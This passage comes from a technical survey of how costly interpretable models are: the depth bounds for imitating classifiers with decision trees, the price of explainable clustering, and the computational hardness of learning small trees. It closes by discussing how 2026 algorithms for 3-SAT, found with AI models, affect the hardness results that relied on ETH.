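Suppose that for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth imitate c with an error above 0.4. Let f(ε) be any proposed bound on the depth needed to reach error ε. For each n, we can choose a distribution on which all trees of depth f(0.4/2^n) have an error above 0.4, then mix these distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The nth distribution has weight 1/2^n, so a tree with an error of at most 0.4/2^n on the mixture has an error of at most 0.4 on the nth distribution. No tree of depth f(0.4/2^n) can do this, so the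 bound fails at arbitrarily small errors. This is true for every f, so c is not interpretable.

Now suppose trees of depth d reach an error of 40% under every distribution. Boosting is a family of methods for combining many weak classifiers into an accurate one, and Bressan and colleagues build the accurate tree in the same spirit:

1. Take a finite set of inputs. The minimax theorem from game theory turns "for every distribution over inputs there is a good tree" into "there is one lottery over trees that is good on every input". On each input, a tree drawn from this lottery is wrong with probability at most 40%.
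2. Draw r trees from the lottery. By uniform convergence, the share of trees that answer "yes" is close to its expected value on all inputs at once, for an r that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The majority vote of the r trees is then right on every input in the set.
3. Turn the vote into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on. The result has depth at most rd.
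4. For an arbitrary distribution, choose the finite set to be a sample large enough that every tree of depth rd has nearly the same error on the sample as on the distribution. The combined tree makes no mistakes on the sample, so its error on the distribution is at most ε.

A smaller ε requires a larger sample in the last step, but it does not change r or d, so the depth stays constant.

If H has infinite VC dimension, the argument for a fixed r fails. Boosting still gives a depth of at most (d/(2γ²))·ln(1/(2ε)), where γ is the trees' advantage over a coin toss (0.1 in this example). It is still unknown whether a constant depth is possible for such classes. For classes of finite VC dimension, the three cases also hold for other measures of complexity, such as circuit size.

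Bressan and colleagues also characterise the functions in each case algebraically. A finite tree is equivalent to a finite combination of base features using "and", "or" and "not". A function is a limit of H if, under every distribution, single base features can match it as closely as desired. For example, "x + y is at least √2" is a limit of similar questions with rational coefficients. When there are countably many possible inputs and H has finite VC dimension, c is interpretable exactly when it is a finite combination of base features and their limits. It is approximable exactly when it can be built from base features with countably many operations. For general inputs, interpretable functions are those that trees of some fixed depth can match as closely as desired under every distribution.

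One example uses the whole numbers from 0 upwards and the questions "is x equal to 1?", "is x equal to 2?" and so on. The function "x is positive" is an endless "or" of these questions, so it is approximable but not interpretable. If half the probability is on 0 and the rest is spread evenly over 1 to 1,000, a tree of depth ten can pick out only ten of the positive numbers and has an error of 49.5%. If the question "is x equal to 0?" is added, a tree of depth one is enough.

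### What the constant is worth

A tree of constant depth may still be far too large to read. A tree of depth 20 can compute any function of 20 yes-or-no variables, so parity on 20 variables is uniformly interpretable, but the tree that computes it exactly has 1,048,576 leaves.

The proof doesn't give a useful constant either. The number of votes r depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of trees and inputs swapped. For trees that ask one question about one of 100 numerical variables, a bound from Soltani Moakhar and colleagues limits the ordinary VC dimension to 153. The general conversion that Bressan and colleagues use still allows a dual dimension of up to about 10^46. The true dual dimension for these trees is only 100, but even that makes r of order 100/γ², or 10,000 votes when each tree has an error of 40%.

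The theorem also shows only that a tree exists, without bounding the data or computing time needed to find it. The right tree may change with the distribution and with the allowed error ε. Suppose every whole number x has some probability, the function is "x is 0", and the available questions have the form "is x between 1 and n?". One question is enough for any error level, but no single n works for all levels. A lender whose applicants change might also need a different tree, although its depth would stay within the same bound.

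### Linear classifiers with a margin

A margin gives a more concrete bound on depth. Suppose every variable is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights in a weighted sum add up to 1. The sum has margin γ if it is at least γ for every "yes" input and at most −γ for every "no" input.

Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that, under any distribution, some question about a single variable then predicts the label with accuracy of at least about (1 + γ)/2. The argument is short when every variable is either −1 or 1. Flipping the sign of each variable that has a negative weight makes all the weights nonnegative. On each input, the variables that agree with the label must then carry at least (1 + γ)/2 of the total weight. Averaging over inputs shows that at least one variable agrees with the label with at least that probability. For γ = 0.2 this is 60%, which is the starting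 point that the theorem of Bressan and colleagues requires, with d = 1.

Their boosting bound then gives a depth of about 196 for an error of 1%, however many variables there are. A complete tree of that depth has about 10^59 leaves. Moshkovitz and colleagues get a much more readable model with a risk score, which adds up points for the conditions an input meets and compares the total with a cut-off. The score needs on the order of ln(1/ε)/γ² conditions, or roughly 100 in this example.

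Some functions that can be written as a short risk score require a very large decision tree. One example is "Approve if at least 11 of these 21 conditions hold." Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) note in *Interpretable DNFs* that a tree that computes this function exactly must have a depth of 21. It also needs at least 705,432 leaves, because it must contain a separate path for each minimal set of condition values that determines the answer.

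Without a linear boundary, a gap between the classes helps much less. Moshkovitz and colleagues show that if any two inputs with different labels differ by at least 2r in some variable, a tree of depth 6n/r classifies every input correctly, where n is the number of variables. The size of that tree can still be exponential in n. This growth is unavoidable in general, because parity has the largest possible gap, r = 1, and still requires a tree of exponential size.

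Moshkovitz and colleagues measured margins on 13 real datasets after removing enough points to make each one linearly separable. Only four had a margin above 0.1, and those required removing between 10% and 35% of the points. The other margins ranged from 0.02 down to 0.000002, too small for the depth guarantee to be useful. But real trees can be far smaller than the guarantee. A mushroom dataset was linearly separable with no points removed and had a margin of 0.02, which gives a depth bound in the thousands. A tree fitted to it with about 11 questions had a test accuracy that rounds to 100%.

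### The choice of base features

The lender's diagonal needs 50 leaves only because each question tests one variable. If the tree can also test whether income exceeds outgoings, it needs two leaves and makes no mistakes. *Proper decision trees* (2025) also contrasts "staircase-like" trees with trees that split along sloping lines, and extends the comparison to curved boundaries. With a quadratic question, the disc also needs only two leaves.

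*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that splitting on weighted sums can reduce the number of questions in a tree but makes each one harder to interpret, especially when many weights are non-zero. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes a compromise in which each question combines at most two variables, so a reader can still see its boundary on a plot.

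The theorem of Bressan and colleagues allows all the complexity to be moved into the base features, because finite VC dimension limits how varied the questions in H are but doesn't require any of them to be readable. For example, if H contains only the question "does this neural network approve the applicant?", its VC dimension is 0 and a tree of depth one imitates the network perfectly.

Conversely, a small tree can easily output exactly 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, but some kinds of neural network cannot. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) shows this for networks with one hidden layer and a limit on a norm that measures their geometric complexity. A network with a smooth output can still recover the box exactly with a suitable cut-off, so the difficulty disappears if only the final yes-or-no decision matters.

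### Trees and rule lists of the same size

Rossman (2020), in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas*, notes that every decision tree with s leaves is equivalent to a rule list with s rules. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* cites a result by Avrim Blum that each rule needs at most log₂ s conditions. A tree with s leaves always has a leaf at depth log₂ s or less. The construction makes the path to that leaf the first rule, removes the leaf from the tree and repeats. A lopsided tree with 1,000 leaves may have paths of 999 questions, but the equivalent rule list needs at most nine conditions per rule.

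The reverse conversion, from a rule list to a tree, can make the model much larger. Suppose a lender uses a list of six rules. Five of them each approve applicants who meet five conditions, with no condition shared between rules, and the sixth refuses everyone else. Cooper and colleagues show that describing the refusals as an "or" of terms takes 5^5 = 3,125 terms, one for each way to fail one condition in every approval rule. Rossman states an inequality by which a tree needs at least as many leaves as there are terms for approvals and refusals together, so this tree needs at least 5 + 3,125 = 3,130 leaves. It must also have a depth of 25.

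For the staircase, a rule list saves only about half the tree's size. The 50-leaf tree becomes a list of 25 approval rules, each with a minimum income and a maximum for outgoings, followed by "otherwise refuse". For parity, Rossman's bounds imply that the number of rules must also grow exponentially with the number of variables.

The figure of 3,130 leaves is for agreement on every input. If all 25 conditions are independent and each holds half the time, a tree that refuses everyone is right 85% of the time. A lender whose applicants often meet four of the five conditions on several routes would need a much larger tree.

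Whether rule lists or decision trees are more general also depends on the base features. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes rule lists as a special kind of decision tree, in which one branch at each step is always a leaf. This is correct if a whole rule counts as one question. Under Rossman's definition, each question in a tree tests a single variable, so trees are a special case of rule lists. If one question in the lender's tree can test whether an applicant meets all the conditions of a route, the tree needs five questions and six leaves.

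## What does a readable clustering cost?

A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups of similar items, as a shop might do with its customers. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020) asked how much worse the groups become if a small decision tree has to define them. No fixed size of tree can imitate every classifier, but in clustering the number of clusters alone limits how much worse a tree can make the groups, and theorists now know that limit almost exactly.

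### Clusters as the leaves of a tree

The two standard versions of the problem, k-medians and k-means, both choose k centres and assign each data point to one of them. In k-medians the aim is to minimise the total distance from the points to their centres, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences on each variable. In k-means the aim is to minimise the total squared straight-line distance. For a single cluster of the values 1, 2 and 9, the best k-medians centre is the median, 2, which gives a total distance of 1 + 0 + 7 = 8. The best k-means centre is the mean, 4, which gives a total squared distance of 9 + 4 + 25 = 38.

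The best clusters can be hard to describe. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) note in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* that when data are split into k clusters, each cluster may have up to k − 1 flat boundaries, and each boundary can depend on a weighted sum of all the variables. The readable version replaces these boundaries with a tree that compares a single variable with a threshold at each step and has exactly k leaves, one per cluster. The tree therefore uses at most k − 1 variables, however many the data have.

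*On the price of explainability for some clustering problems* (Laber and Murtinho, 2021) defines the price of explainability as the largest ratio, over all datasets, of the cost of the best readable clustering to the cost of the best unrestricted one. This is an interpretability tax in approximation error, expressed as a ratio instead of a difference.

### Cutting at random

The Random Thresholds algorithm converts an existing clustering into a tree. Suppose a shop groups its customers by visits per month and items per visit, and k-medians has produced three centres: A at (1, 1), B at (7, 3) and C at (3, 9). A customer at (2, 2) belongs to A, at a distance of 1 + 1 = 2. One run of the algorithm might go as follows:

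1. List every threshold that separates at least two centres. For visits these lie between 1 and 7 and for items between 1 and 9, a total length of 14.
2. Pick one uniformly at random, say "at most 5 items?". This splits C from A and B, and the customer stays with A and B.
3. Repeat within each group that still has more than one centre. The thresholds that separate A from B have a total length of 8, with 6 for visits and 2 for items. A draw of "at most 4 visits?" separates them and leaves the customer with A.
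4. Stop when every leaf contains one centre.

A less lucky draw in step 3, such as "at most 1.5 visits?", would have put the customer with B, at a distance of 6. The table gives the average outcome for this customer after each possible first cut.

| First cut | Probability | Centres left with the customer | Average final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits or items between 1 and 2 | 2/14 | B and C | 6.8 |
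| Visits or items between 2 and 3 | 2/14 | A | 2 |
| Visits between 3 and 7 | 4/14 | A and C | 3.2 |
| Items between 3 and 9 | 6/14 | A and B | 3 |

Over all runs the average distance is about 3.46, or 1.73 times the original 2.

Random cuts work because they rarely separate a point from its centre when the two are close. The probability of separation is at most the distance between them divided by the total length of the available thresholds. Gamlath, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* that the algorithm uses only the centres, not the data points. The tree therefore cannot overfit any more than the original clustering did, and the same guarantee holds in expectation for future customers.

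### The exact price for k-medians

Gupta and colleagues prove that the expected cost of a Random Thresholds tree is at most 1 + H_(k−1) times the cost of the original clustering, where

H_(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1).

The limit is 2.5 for three clusters, 1 + H_9 (about 3.83) for ten, and still only 8.48 for a thousand. At least one tree must do as well as the average, so the same limit applies to the price of explainability.

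The harmonic sum comes from a simple worst case. A point lies at the origin, its own centre is at distance 1, and the other k − 1 centres are at a very large distance M, each on a separate axis. While j distant centres remain, the next cut removes the point's own centre with probability 1/(jM + 1). The point then ends up at distance M, so this adds M/(jM + 1), or almost exactly 1/j, to the expected cost. Adding these terms for j from k − 1 down to 1 gives H_(k−1), and the original distance adds the extra 1. Most of the proof shows that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

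No algorithm can guarantee a much better result on every dataset. Gupta and colleagues construct data on which every tree has a cost of at least (1 − o(1)) ln k times the optimum, where o(1) is a quantity that approaches 0 as k grows. Since 1 + H_(k−1) is also (1 + o(1)) ln k, the ratio of the two bounds approaches 1 as k grows.

The construction places one centre at the origin and one data point one unit along each axis. Each of the other centres has the value 1 on some set of variables and 0 elsewhere. Many more data points sit exactly on the centres, which forces the tree to separate every centre from the others. To separate the origin from another centre, the tree must cut on a variable in that centre's set, and the same cut separates the data point on that axis from the origin and assigns it to a distant centre. The tree therefore has to cut on at least one variable from every set. If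 there are k sets, each containing half of k variables, they can be chosen so that this takes log₂ k cuts. Each separated point is then about k/2 from its assigned centre instead of 1, which gives a ratio of about 0.72 ln k. A better choice of sets raises the ratio to ln k.

Choosing cuts more carefully can make the result worse. The original algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues picks the cut that separates the fewest points from their centres, and its k-medians guarantee is only of order k. Gamlath and colleagues show that the loss can be that large. They add one variable per centre on which a cut separates slightly fewer points than the alternatives but splits off only that centre. The algorithm then makes a long series of these cuts, each of which separates more points from their centres.

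Some datasets have a tree with a much lower cost than the worst case, but that tree may be hard to find. Gupta and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tree whose cost is less than about (ln k)/2 times that of the best tree.

### Why squared distances cost more

For k-means, the price is at least of order k and at most of order k ln ln k. These bounds are close, since ln ln k is only about 2.6 for a million clusters. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the price is of order k.

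In k-medians, a mistake adds more to the cost when the wrong centre is farther away, but it is also proportionally less likely. k-means squares the distances, so the cost of a mistake grows faster than its probability falls. For example, a single variable might have centres at −1 and 10 and a point at 0. A uniformly random cut between the centres separates the point from its own centre with probability 1/11. In k-medians, this mistake raises the point's cost from 1 to 10, so the expected cost is about 1.8. In k-means, it raises the cost from 1 to 100, so the expected cost is 10.

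Gamlath and colleagues reduce this risk by making a cut less likely the closer it is to a centre, which lowers the expected k-means cost in the example to about 2.6. With many centres, however, every useful cut may still separate some point from its centre. Gamlath and colleagues construct a dataset in which the k centres take the values 0 to k − 1 on every variable, in an order that changes from one variable to the next. Each centre has two points per variable, one a unit above it and one a unit below it on that variable. Any cut that separates two centres also separates some point from its own centre, and because there are only k leaves, some leaf must then mix points from different groups.

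With 101 centres, this dataset has 10,100 variables and about 2.04 million points. The unrestricted clustering costs 1 per point under either objective. Any two centres are 343,400 apart in k-medians distance, so putting one point in the wrong group raises the total cost by about a sixth. The squared distance between the centres is about 17.3 million, so in k-means the same mistake multiplies the total by more than nine. As the number of centres, k, grows, the k-medians increase remains about a sixth, while the k-means increase grows in proportion to k.

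Gupta and colleagues show that the losses at successive levels of the tree cannot add up to order k ln k, the total if a factor of k were lost at each of log₂ k levels, the fewest a tree with k leaves can have. Cuts that lose as much as possible also tend to divide the centres fairly evenly. If each part has half the centres, the possible loss halves at every level, and k + k/2 + k/4 + … adds up to only 2k. Less even cuts lose less each.

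The price is also much lower when the data have few variables. Gupta and colleagues cite a result by Moses Charikar and Lunjia Hu that the k-means price for d variables is k^(1−2/d), up to logarithmic factors. For two variables only the logarithmic factors remain, and for four the price grows roughly as the square root of k.

### Trees with more than k leaves

Allowing a few extra clusters removes most of the worst-case increase in the k-means objective. Konstantin Makarychev and Liren Shan proved that a tree with (1 + δ)k clusters can achieve an objective at most on the order of (ln k)²·ln ln k/δ times that of the best unrestricted clustering with k clusters. For a fixed δ, this bound grows far more slowly than k. With δ = 0.1, or 10% more clusters, the shop that asked for ten customer groups would get eleven.

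Another option is to keep ten clusters but let several leaves belong to the same one. Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020), in *ExKMC*, tested this on eleven datasets and found that two to four times as many leaves as clusters were enough to come within 1–2% of the cost of standard k-means. For ten clusters, the tree has 19 to 39 questions instead of nine.

Argov and Wagner (2025) note in *SPEX* that with k leaves, each cluster has exactly one explanation, such as "more than 5 items per visit". With more leaves, some clusters have several explanations, and two customers can be in the same group for unrelated reasons.

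Even a tree with only k leaves can produce long explanations. If each of ten centres differs from the rest only by a high value on its own variable, every cut splits off a single centre, and the longest path has nine questions. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (Fleissner, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) cites a proof that it is not generally possible to make such trees shallower for k-means or k-medians.

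### Costs on real data

Measured k-means costs are far below the worst case. Laber and Murtinho compared two tree-building algorithms on ten datasets with 2 to 20 clusters. Trees from the algorithm of Dasgupta and colleagues had 1.00 to 1.30 times the k-means cost of ordinary k-means. Laber and Murtinho's greedy algorithm, which picks the cut that increases this cost least, had a highest ratio of 1.21.

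However, a low cost ratio doesn't mean that the tree finds the same groups. If k-means reduces the cost by only 2% compared with putting everything in one cluster, then that single cluster has a ratio of about 1.02, and no sensible tree has a higher one. Argov and Wagner measured agreement between groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The table shows Laber and Murtinho's cost ratios for their greedy algorithm beside Argov and Wagner's results for how well EMN, an algorithm with a worst-case guarantee of order k ln k, agrees with k-means.

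| Dataset | Clusters | Cost ratio | Agreement with k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Iris | 3 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| Newsgroups (text) | 20 | 1.01 | 0.16 |

The last two rows are only a rough comparison, because the two papers represent the images and texts by different variables.

Argov and Wagner's method, SPEX, has no worst-case guarantee for the clustering cost. It links every pair of points in the same cluster and looks for thresholds that break few of these links relative to the number of links on each side. When the starting point was k-means, SPEX agreed with k-means as closely as EMN did on all five small datasets, and less closely than EMN on all five larger ones. The standard tree-fitting method CART did much worse on most of the larger datasets. Its criterion favours cuts that separate different clusters but does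 not penalise cuts that split a cluster.

SPEX can also start from clusterings that have no centres, such as spectral clustering, which links neighbouring points in chains and can find curved groups. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, spectral clustering scored 0.75 for agreement with the true digits, and k-means scored 0.36. The SPEX tree built from the spectral clustering scored only 0.22, and the EMN tree built from the k-means clustering scored 0.25, so spectral clustering lost more agreement when converted to a tree.

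The variables in that test were 512 neural network outputs, which make poor features for a readable tree. On a dry-bean dataset with 16 variables, the SPEX tree scored 0.56, while the spectral clustering it started from scored 0.59. Trees that split on weighted sums of variables are harder to read but can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly.

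## How hard is it to find a good small tree or formula?

A small tree or formula can fit the data well but take too long to find. If the learner stops searching early, it incurs optimisation error, meaning that the model it returns fits worse than the best one it could have found. If it instead switches to a form that is easier to search, it may need more data.

### Three terms or a million clauses

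Suppose a lender records 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant and approves anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one of three routes. This rule is a DNF formula with three terms. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that, unless RP = NP, no algorithm can learn such rules and return them as three-term DNF formulas in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time, given a solution. RP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time, never answering "yes" wrongly and missing a true "yes" at most half the time. Most theorists believe RP is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it.

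The proof turns a colouring problem into a learning problem. The task is to give each point of a network one of three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. A fast algorithm for this would solve every problem in NP. The translation gives each point a variable and creates these examples:

- for each point, an approved applicant with a 0 for that point and a 1 for every other point
- for each link, a refused applicant with a 0 for both ends of the link and a 1 for every other point

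If a colouring exists, a three-term formula fits. Its red term is the "and" of the variables for all points that are not red. A red point's applicant has a 0 only at that point, so it meets the red term. A link's applicant fails the red term because at least one end of the link is not red. The terms for the other two colours work the same way.

Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples gives a colouring, in which each point takes the colour of a term that its applicant meets. Two linked points can't get the same colour. If both their applicants met the same term, that term couldn't mention either point, so it would also accept the applicant for the link, which the formula must reject. A learner that draws from these examples and must get its error below one divided by the number of examples has to classify them all correctly, and so find a colouring.

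The same rule is easy to learn when written as an "and" of clauses. Each clause joins one condition from each of the three routes with "or", for instance "has a steady income, or has a guarantor, or wants a small loan", and the new form includes every such clause. The two forms are equivalent. An applicant who completes a route satisfies every clause, since each clause contains a condition from that route. An applicant who fails all three routes has failed a condition in each, and so fails the clause that joins those conditions.

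The learner can treat each possible clause as a new variable and use the deletion method for "and" formulas, removing every clause that an approved applicant fails. With 100 variables and their negations there are about 1.35 million clauses, which a computer can check quickly. The learned formula never approves anyone whom the true rule refuses, because approved applicants satisfy every clause of the true rule, so the method never removes those clauses.

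The switch requires more data, as the earlier count for 20 variables showed. The sample bound is of order 3n for three-term formulas and n³ for the clauses, so for n = 100 it rises from about 300 to about a million, before dividing by the target risk. The clause form is also unreadable, because three routes with ten conditions each, which fit on one page, become 1,000 clauses. A lender who insists on the three-term form can use the smaller sample, but trying every formula would mean checking up to 3^300, or about 10^143.

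### The smallest tree that fits

In 1976, Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the smallest decision tree that perfectly fits a dataset is NP-complete, for trees whose questions can be more complex than checking the value of one variable. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, describe a simple construction behind most later hardness results for ordinary trees. It starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element.

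Suppose a lender wants the shortest list of warning signs such that every past default showed at least one of them. The data are the defaults and one reliable borrower with no warning signs. In any tree that fits these data, the reliable borrower answers "no" to every question on the way to a leaf. Every default must leave that path at some question, so the questions on the path form a valid list. If the shortest list has k signs, the smallest tree therefore has k + 1 leaves. A fast way to find the smallest tree would also solve set cover quickly, and set cover is NP-hard.

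The obvious exact method is dynamic programming. For every combination of answers, it finds the smallest tree for the matching data. It does this by trying each remaining question next and adding the sizes of the two smallest subtrees. The question about each variable may be answered "yes", answered "no" or not yet asked, so n variables give 3^n combinations. That is 3.5 billion for 20 variables and about 5 × 10^47 for 100.

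In 1989 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler found a much faster algorithm, which learns a tree with s leaves in time n^O(log s). It searches by rank, a measure of how bushy a tree is. A single leaf has rank 0. If a tree's two subtrees have different ranks, the tree has the higher rank, and if they have the same rank, the tree's rank is one higher. A long chain of questions has rank 1, a complete tree of depth d has rank d, and any tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s.

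To find a tree of rank r, the algorithm tries each variable as the first question and looks for a tree of rank r − 1 on one side of the split. Once it finds one, it keeps that question and searches the other side for a tree of rank r. It never has to go back and try another variable, because if a tree of rank r fits all the data, a tree of rank r also fits any subset of the data.

However, a tree of low rank can have many leaves. If a 16-leaf tree over 100 variables would fit, the algorithm guarantees only a tree of rank 4, which can have up to 4.1 million leaves. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler listed finding smaller trees as an open problem. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, report no algorithmic progress on it since 1989. Guaranteeing a tree is therefore easier than guaranteeing one that someone can read.

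### When the learner can ask questions

In the results so far, the learner receives random examples. Sometimes it can instead choose an input and get its label, which theorists call a query. A company converting a trained neural network into a tree can do this, since it can run the network on any input.

The set-cover construction no longer makes learning hard if the learner can make queries. If the hidden rule is "at least one of these warning signs is present", the learner can ask about an applicant with only the first sign, then one with only the second, and so on. With 100 possible signs, 100 queries reveal the whole rule. For a rule in which extra "yes" answers never turn an approval into a refusal, Valiant's method starts with an approved applicant and goes through the "yes" answers one at a time, changing each to "no" if the applicant would still be approved. The remaining "yes" answers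 form one term of the formula.

Koch and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding a tree of the smallest size remains NP-hard with queries, even though such methods had made a fast algorithm for small trees seem within reach. Their proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. The function to be learned answers "yes" when the input marks exactly the two ends of a link. Anyone with a list of the links can answer queries about this function without knowing the smallest cover, whereas answering queries in the set-cover construction required knowing it.

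The size of the smallest tree depends on the size of the smallest cover. For a network with n points, m links and a smallest cover of k points, the tree has between k + m and k + m + mn leaves. With 10 points, 15 links and a cover of 6, this is between 21 and 171, too wide a range to determine k. The proof therefore uses an enlarged function, for which k + m is multiplied by ℓ + 1 in both bounds but the term mn is unchanged. With ℓ = 1,000, a cover of 6 gives between 21,021 and 21,171 leaves, and a cover of 7 gives at least 22,022.

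Koch and colleagues rule out a much smaller tree that is right on almost every input, which would be enough for a learner. They identify a small set of inputs that forces any accurate tree to be large, and place the probability on that set. The result holds even when the learner may make a fixed proportion of errors, whereas earlier results for random examples required the permitted error to shrink as the problem grew.

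Finding a small, accurate tree remains hard even if the tree can be twice as large as necessary, which a reader would probably accept. The 2024 paper shows that, for any constant C, finding an accurate tree with at most C times the optimal number of leaves is hard unless RP = NP. The proof first establishes a small gap, such as 1%, between tree sizes that a fast algorithm cannot tell apart. It then combines r separate copies of the function into one that outputs "yes" when an odd number of the copies do. Tree sizes multiply across copies, so the gap becomes 1.01^r, which passes 2 at 70 copies. The size of the new problem is polynomial for any fixed r, with an exponent that depends on r.

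### Easier distributions

All of these hardness results allow the worst possible distribution of inputs. If every input is equally likely and the learner can query the label of any input it chooses, an algorithm by Guy Blanc and colleagues finds an accurate tree in almost polynomial time.

*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies product distributions, in which the variables are independent but each may have its own probability of being 1. Its algorithm is greedy, like CART, but chooses questions by influence, the probability that redrawing one variable at random changes the answer. It repeatedly splits the leaf with the highest value of influence times the probability of reaching the leaf. Measuring influence takes queries, because the learner has to compare the answers for two inputs that differ in a single variable.

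Influence can reveal variables that CART misses. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two variables is 1, and 18 other variables are irrelevant. If all inputs are equally likely, the two relevant variables each have an influence of 1/2 and the others have none, so the algorithm finds the correct four-leaf tree. CART compares the proportions of labels on the two sides of a split. These are equal for every variable, so CART can't tell which two are relevant.

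The guarantee is still weak. If the optimal tree is a complete tree with s leaves, the greedy tree has at most (e/ε)^((log₂ s)²) leaves, where e is about 2.72 and ε is the error. For s = 4 and an error of 5%, this bound is 8.7 million leaves. The exponent depends on the optimal tree's maximum depth multiplied by its average depth, so the bound is better for a lopsided tree in which most inputs reach a leaf early than for a complete tree of the same maximum depth.

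Moakhar and colleagues cite a 2022 hardness result to argue that a bound of this kind is nearly the best possible. That result concerns arbitrary distributions, so it doesn't rule out a much smaller guarantee for independent variables. It has also since lost its main assumption.

### Showing that a tree is needlessly complex

An auditor might only want to know whether a lender's model is more complicated than it needs to be. If someone produces a smaller tree, the auditor can easily check it by comparing the two models on a random sample of applicants. Finding a smaller tree, or proving that none exists, is hard.

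Even when the lender's model is itself a decision tree, finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues show that this remains true when the two trees have to agree only on a small given set of inputs. An earlier paper, *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022), gives a lower bound for the easier task of deciding whether any tree of depth d fits, without having to produce it. The bound is exponential in a power of d, but it relies on an assumption that later turned out to be false.

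Known methods are faster if they don't have to be reliable for functions in a large middle range. One takes time 2^O(d)·n to distinguish functions that have a tree of depth d from those that no tree of depth d² approximates. An auditor who sets d = 5 and gets a "yes" learns that some tree of depth 25 comes close to the model. A "no" means that five questions are too few to match the model exactly. If the depth needed lies in between, the method may give either answer.

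### The end of the exponential time hypothesis

Hardness proofs for learning show that a fast learner would give a fast algorithm for some other problem, so they depend on the assumption that no such algorithm exists. For many of the strongest bounds, this assumption was the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. ETH is the hypothesis that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) on n variables.

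ETH is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm by one of its AI models that solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes ETH with an algorithm whose core an internal Claude model found on October 16 without human input. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) notes that a simpler proof was available by late November.

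In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH are not necessarily false now that ETH is. They have lost their proofs. The effect on learning trees depends on what each proof assumed:

| Lower bound | Assumption | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a dataset with the smallest tree (1976) | P ≠ NP | Stands |
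| Returning a three-term formula, or the smallest tree, from random examples (1988) | RP ≠ NP | Stands |
| Finding the smallest tree with queries (2023), or one within a constant factor of it (2024) | RP ≠ NP | Stands |
| Time n^Ω(log log s), up to smaller factors, for a tree of any size (2022) | Randomised ETH | Lost its support |
| Time n^Ω(log s) for a tree of size s (2022) | Randomised ETH | Lost its support |
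| Time exponential in a power of d to decide whether a depth-d tree fits (2022) | Randomised ETH | Recoverable from a weaker assumption |
| Time n^Ω(log s) for a tree of any size (2022) | Set-cover conjecture | Conjecture open, with less evidence behind it |

"Randomised ETH", which extends ETH to algorithms that use random numbers, was also refuted, since the new algorithms need no randomness. Results that assume P ≠ NP or RP ≠ NP are unaffected because the new running time, 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), is still far above polynomial. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics as of December 3.

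The 2024 paper also rules out approximation factors that grow with the size of the tree, assuming that SAT has no randomised quasipolynomial algorithm, meaning one whose running time has a power of log n in the exponent. The new algorithms are much slower than that, so this bound still stands. A 2009 result by Michael Alekhnovich and colleagues rules out learning trees from random examples in polynomial time, even if the output may be larger than necessary. It assumes that SAT has no subexponential algorithm. This assumption fails if "subexponential" means 2^o(n), but could still hold if it means 2^(n^a) for some fixed a below 1.

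Based on that distinction, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1−a)) for any fixed a > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it because they don't save a fixed power of n in the exponent. The paper proves that many bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent, provided the reduction from 3-SAT enlarges the problem only polynomially.

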